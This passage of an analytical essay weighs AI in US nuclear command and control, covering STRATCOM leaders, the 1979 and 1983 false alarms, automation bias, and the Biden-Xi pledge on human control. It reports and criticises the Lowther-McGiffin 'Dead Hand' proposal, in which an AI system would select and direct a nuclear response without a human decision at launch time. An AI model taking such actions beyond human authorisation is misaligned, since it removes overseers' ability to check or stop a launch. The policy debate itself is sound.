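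In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China backed the rule, agreeing that AI must never replace human judgment in authorizing or carrying out a nuclear launch. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, cites their agreement as evidence of a growing international consensus.

The rule allows many uses of AI around the decision. Air Force and Space Force officials quoted in The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* want it to speed up decision cycles and get orders to the forces quickly and securely. They say humans will always be "in or at least on the loop". A person in the loop has to approve an action before it happens, while a person on the loop supervises and can step in. The second arrangement is weaker when there are only minutes to notice a mistake.

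Admiral Richard Correll, whose name is easy to confuse with Charles Richard's, succeeded Cotton in December 2025. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World* (2025) describes Correll's interest in technology as a continuation of Cotton's. According to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, Correll has since told an intelligence conference that AI and autonomy are among the things changing the threats the country faces.

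Both commanders have said much more publicly about what AI is for than about which systems are in use, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has yet saved a president any time. More is known about the replacement of the command aircraft. In April 2024 the Air Force hired Sierra Nevada Corporation to build a successor to the E-4B, the flying command post for the president and other national leaders. That December the Navy chose Northrop Grumman to build the E-130J, which will relay orders to the missile submarines. The E-130J is based on the C-130J transport, a choice Richard had defended to reporters in January 2021. Both aircraft are meant to keep orders reaching the forces if command posts on the ground are destroyed, but neither will give earlier warning of an attack.

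## Whether a shorter clock calls for faster command

Supporters of faster command argue that new weapons may leave leaders less time, that leaders must still be able to respond in the time they have, and that faster processing would recover some of the lost time. This argument holds only if responding means launching before the attack lands. A president who can safely wait to respond may still be in great danger, but does not have to decide within minutes.

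Richard asserted that warning was shrinking, and he wanted parts of the system, such as the radio links to submarines, to work faster. He did not argue that a president must fire before impact. One of the two answers he offered in 2021 was a posture that did not depend on the lost warning, which would reduce the need for a fast decision. His fullest remark about AI as commander concerned the days before a launch. Other people have made the complete argument that shorter warning calls for faster command.

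STRATCOM moved closer to faster command after Richard left. General Cotton told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, contrast this with the Pentagon's 2018 nuclear policy review, which did not mention AI. They list shorter decision timelines as a benefit of expert systems, programs that apply specialists' knowledge to a particular case.

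But "shorter decision timelines" can mean two opposite things. If software halves the 8 minutes of assessment in the baseline example, the president has 16 minutes to decide instead of 12. If advisers then expect an answer as soon as the software finishes, the president gains no time and the crisis moves faster. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), some participants at a February 2025 workshop feared that quick AI analysis could encourage quick decisions and so use up the time it was supposed to create.

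### The proposal for an automated response

The argument for speed went furthest in August 2019, three months before Richard took command. In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) wrote that warning had fallen from hours in the bomber age to about 30 minutes for a land-based missile and 15 for one from a submarine. They expected hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles to shorten it further, which might leave a president at most six minutes to decide. Earlier in the article, they had quoted Richard Moore's estimate of six minutes for a hypersonic cruise missile, but that was the missile's whole flight time.

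Their solution was for the president to approve a set of responses before the crisis. In an attack, an AI system would detect the incoming weapons, select the approved response that fitted and direct the forces to carry it out.

The Soviet Union had built a more limited system called Perimeter. Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT, describes it in a background paper in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). Once someone had activated Perimeter and certain conditions were met, it would enable a launch without further action by the leadership. Lowther and McGiffin's system would also select the response, based on its own assessment of the attack.

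Lowther and McGiffin also considered three alternatives. The United States could build forces able to absorb a surprise attack, for example by putting its new land-based missiles on roads and railways instead of in silos. It could improve intelligence and strike first when an attack seemed imminent. Or it could place missiles near its opponents' borders, giving them equally short warning and a reason to negotiate. Lowther and McGiffin admitted that every option carried serious risks and said they mainly wanted the problem recognized. They also conceded that AI might relieve the time pressure only "to a small degree". Still, in March 2024 they published a follow-up in War on the Rocks, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*.

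O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, rejected both the problem and the solution. He argued that the Avangard glider is slower than an ordinary missile over a long flight, and that submarines have been able to fire cruise missiles at Washington for decades. Russia's new nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, threatens ports but could not reach STRATCOM's inland headquarters at Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska. He granted that a glider's target is hard to predict, but thought the president would still know how many gliders were coming. He was right that flight times had barely changed, but he gave less weight to late radar confirmation, which is a stronger reason for concern.

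O'Brien's objection to the automated system holds even if warning time has shrunk. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned a program that mastered the board game Go, and O'Brien pointed out that a Go player always knows where the pieces are. In a war, an opponent would feed false data to American sensors and then attack the sensors and the links between them. People would struggle to tell what was real, and he saw no sign that a computer would do better.

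O'Brien nonetheless wanted AI in intelligence work, and gave an example from 1962. American intelligence had photographs of a Soviet cargo ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, loading at a naval base that stored nuclear warheads, and photographs of it unloading in Cuba just before the missile crisis. Analysts did not connect the two sets until January 1963. In the meantime, military leaders were planning to bomb and invade the island. If software had matched the photographs, those leaders could have known that nuclear warheads were probably already there. This is close to the use of AI that Richard later described, because it helps leaders before anyone has launched.

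### Waiting instead of launching

The strongest alternative to a faster decision is a force that lets the president wait. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, argued for decades that the United States should stop planning to launch on warning. William Perry, a former secretary of defense, and Tom Collina made the same case in their 2020 book *The Button*. They thought a president was more likely to launch because of a false alarm than to face a surprise attack on the silos, and that the submarines would deter such an attack anyway. All three were criticizing a long-standing American policy, not a position particular to Richard.

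Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, distinguishes three options. Launch on tactical warning means firing once sensors have clearly confirmed a large attack. Launch under attack, as Hays uses it, means firing after the first nuclear explosions on American or allied territory, though many writers, and the earlier discussion here, use the term for firing before any weapon lands. Riding out means waiting, perhaps until the attack is over, to learn what has survived and what response makes sense. American plans include elements of all three, and the government deliberately does not disclose which it would choose.

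The case for keeping the early option is that it helps deter an attack. An opponent has less reason to attack the silos if it believes they may be empty when its warheads arrive. The option can deter even if no president ever intends to use it. The drawback is that the forces must stay ready to carry it out, and a missile fired because of a false alarm cannot be called back.

Richard's testimony gives some support to both sides. He said the submarines give the president "significant latitude", by which he meant a choice of options, but because they can survive an attack they also give the president more time. Richard also called the land-based missiles the most responsive part of the arsenal and valued their ability to hit targets that might soon move. He added that their dispersal gives an attacker an "intractable targeting problem". Small surprise attacks, which leave the least warning,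 could not destroy so many silos, so they give a president little reason to launch the missiles in a hurry.

Waiting carries its own risks to leadership and communications. Hays notes that submarines face persistent communication problems in combat. They stay submerged to remain hidden and receive orders by very-low-frequency radio, sometimes from aircraft trailing long antennas. Nuclear explosions can disrupt radio signals, and an attack on Washington could kill the president. Lowther and McGiffin listed the loss of leaders and damage to the command system among the main drawbacks of absorbing a first strike.

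The submarines themselves might also become easier to find. Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, warns that AI able to track submarines and mobile launchers reliably would undermine confidence in retaliation. Such tracking would seriously weaken the case for waiting, but it remains a possibility rather than a present capability.

Fixing these weaknesses does not require a faster launch. O'Brien suggested mobile command posts, backup communications and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air, which would keep a president safe for longer. He also mentioned the British practice of leaving sealed instructions aboard missile submarines in case the government is destroyed. Hays knows of no public evidence that American submarines carry such instructions. Long notes that the United States has at various times prepared for the possible loss of its leaders by setting a clear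 line of succession and delegating authority to commanders. The Soviet leadership trusted neither method and built Perimeter instead.

In the baseline example, instant assessment would save at most 8 minutes, while a president whose successors and radio links are likely to survive gains hours or days. The Federation of American Scientists' 2025 workshop reached a related conclusion, that decision time "can be created through a variety of means". Its organizers recommended comparing AI with changes in doctrine and simpler equipment before adopting it. The measures Richard lists (dispersal, hardening, redundancy and mobility) would fit well in that comparison.

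### What minutes and doubt do in a false alarm

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defense headquarters in Colorado and at other command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack. Data from a training exercise had entered the live warning system. Officers opened a threat assessment conference, in which commanders examine the warning data together. Fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found that neither had detected any missiles. The alarm lasted about six minutes. As Hays notes, the officers never moved on to the next stage, a missile attack conference, in which they would have coordinated a response.

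Suppose that the alarm had followed the timeline in the worked example, appearing 2 minutes after a supposed launch, so that the correction came six minutes later, at minute 8. With the usual 8 minutes of assessment, officers would still have been examining the evidence. If software had instead accepted the false data and completed the assessment instantly, the conference with the president would have ended at minute 7, and the president could have ordered a launch one minute before anyone discovered the mistake.

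The president would not have had to choose that soon. With a 32-minute flight and 5 minutes to carry out the order, the deadline would have been minute 27, 19 minutes after the correction. Faster assessment would therefore have been harmless if the president had used the extra time to wait while officers checked the sensors, but dangerous if everyone had stopped checking once the software gave its answer.

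The check worked because the satellites and radars had not received the training data. Independent evidence makes a large difference when real attacks are rare. Suppose that 1,000 satellite alarms are false for every one that is real, that radar always detects a real attack, and that it wrongly confirms a false alarm one time in 100. The odds against the attack being real are 1,000 to 1 after the satellite alarm and 10 to 1 after the radar confirms it. If the same corrupted data have reached both displays, the odds are still 1,000 to 1 after the second display shows an attack.

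In a severe crisis a real attack is more likely, so any alarm is more credible. But an AI system that combines many sensors could make one bad input look like agreement among all of them. Shanahan is concerned about errors that spread this way. They could begin outside NC3, in an intelligence program or a conventional weapon system, and reach the president's advisers without anyone knowing that AI had shaped the evidence.

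Long is less worried. He points out that computers already do much of the processing of American infrared and radar warning data, and he judges the added risk of an AI false alarm to be "likely modest". He may be right about how often false alarms would occur, but the critics' stronger point is about how people respond to one.

In September 1983, the Soviet warning system reported several American missile launches. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided that the report was a false alarm and did not tell his superiors that an attack was under way. He later explained that a real first strike was unlikely to begin with only a few missiles. In a paper for the Federation of American Scientists, Anthony Aguirre, director of the Future of Life Institute, cites Petrov's decision as a rare exception. He argues that people under pressure tend to accept what a machine reports,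 a habit known as automation bias.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this tendency in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task in a national security setting and varied whether the advice came from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect leveled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public and were not responding to a nuclear attack, so the results don't show how often a president would defer to a machine. But they suggest that a short introduction to AI could make officers trust it more than they should.

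The wording and appearance of a warning also matter. Jon Wolfsthal, who then led the federation's work on global risk, gave the example of a green box reading "missile fueling identified" and a flashing red one reading "missile launch preparation detected". The same evidence could produce either message, so whoever designs the screen influences the decision long before the crisis.

The critics accept some uses of AI in warning. Shanahan grants that it could improve early warning and the tracking of an opponent's forces. Mishra and Reiner describe a system called Pathfinder that combines data from more than 300 sensors for North American air defense and lets operators assess threats faster. Hays thinks that well-designed AI could make warning data clearer and so allow more people to confer for longer. The same software could also serve a hasty process. Hays also notes that engineers deliberately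 designed the electronic locks on nuclear weapons to slow the process down and allow a last human check.

### The other side's clock

Richard described the danger of haste most clearly when writing about China. He testified in 2021 that China kept most of its nuclear forces in a peacetime status but that "increasing evidence" suggested it had moved a portion to a launch-on-warning posture. China was also improving its early-warning satellites and a command system that would let orders skip levels of command. Richard thought the shift made errors more likely because Chinese forces were immature and short of time.

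Inexperience is much less of a problem for the United States than for China, but experience did not prevent the false alarm of 1979, which came 19 years after the first large American missile-warning radar began operating. Lack of time is a problem for any country that plans to launch before an attack lands. If American warning time is shrinking, as Richard said, the risk of error in an American launch on warning is growing as a result. Richard did not draw this conclusion, but it gives him a good reason to prefer the posture changes he proposed to making the same decision faster.

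American and Chinese choices also affect each other. If China believes that American missiles can arrive sooner or that American sensors can find its mobile launchers, it expects less warning and may keep more missiles ready to fire. That leaves the United States more exposed to a Chinese mistake. Some experts at the 2025 workshop thought China was already building up its nuclear forces because it worried about whether they would survive. They reported that each country assumes the other is bringing AI into its nuclear forces.

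This objection applies to some kinds of speed more than others. Software that locates Chinese launchers and assigns weapons to them could make a first strike more effective, while software that helps American officers read a radar faster does not shorten the flight of an American missile toward China. Richard's proposed network was to connect any sensor with the best-placed weapon, which would help stop an incoming missile and might also help attack launchers on the ground. Chinese planners would find it hard to tell how the United States meant to use it.

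Delay can also help end a crisis. At the Federation of American Scientists' February 2026 roundtable, one panelist said slow human channels, including diplomacy, give governments a chance to de-escalate. The federation reported that speed was the participants' most consistent worry, although they also saw how AI might improve monitoring and warning. Lowther and McGiffin, by contrast, suggested that giving an opponent less time could push it toward arms control. They cited the 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles, but Europe had already lived with the danger of those missiles for years.

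### What a promise of human control settles

Shanahan stresses that the 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear launches is not binding. A participant in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* would not call it an agreement, only evidence that the two countries have the same intent. In the same discussion, Chris McGuire warned against reading the statement as a ban on AI throughout NC3, where he wants a great deal of AI to be used.

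The statement is incompatible with Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, unless approving a set of responses in advance counts as human control of a launch. It leaves open how much of the evidence AI may select and how long the president should have to examine it. STRATCOM's 2025 pledge is broader. It promises a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as those that carry it out, though a person could approve each step without having time to check any of them.

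Long shows how gradually the human role could change. The president's nuclear options are now in a paper binder. Officials could put the same pages on a tablet, then add links to databases, then have the software predict what the president wants to know, and finally have it recommend a response with arguments for and against. A human would make the decision in every version. Long considers each step potentially reasonable but probably riskier than the one before.

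The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025) presents four imagined futures written for a workshop in April 2025. In the most stable of these, the nuclear powers have promised human oversight, but some strategists doubt that the promise would survive the time pressure of a crisis. The futures are prompts for discussion, not evidence that the promise would fail. The institute's follow-up project is due to deliver its final recommendations by late 2026, according to its *Meet the Executive Committee Members, Working Group Co-Chairs, and Working Group Experts* (2026).

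Shanahan, the institute and the federation all discuss AI in nuclear command generally, and where they discuss STRATCOM's plans, they quote Cotton rather than Richard. Their warnings apply to Richard's ideas where faster processing would shape a decision made after a launch. They apply less to his hope of understanding an opponent days earlier, when officers have time to check the software's findings.

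A human check is most useful when the person can say no, which requires independent evidence and a tolerable alternative to launching. In the late-detection example, the president has 2 minutes. A president who trusts the submarines and the radio links to them can let that time pass and ask the officers to check the warning again, but one who believes the silo missiles are the only means of retaliation can hardly use it to question the warning.
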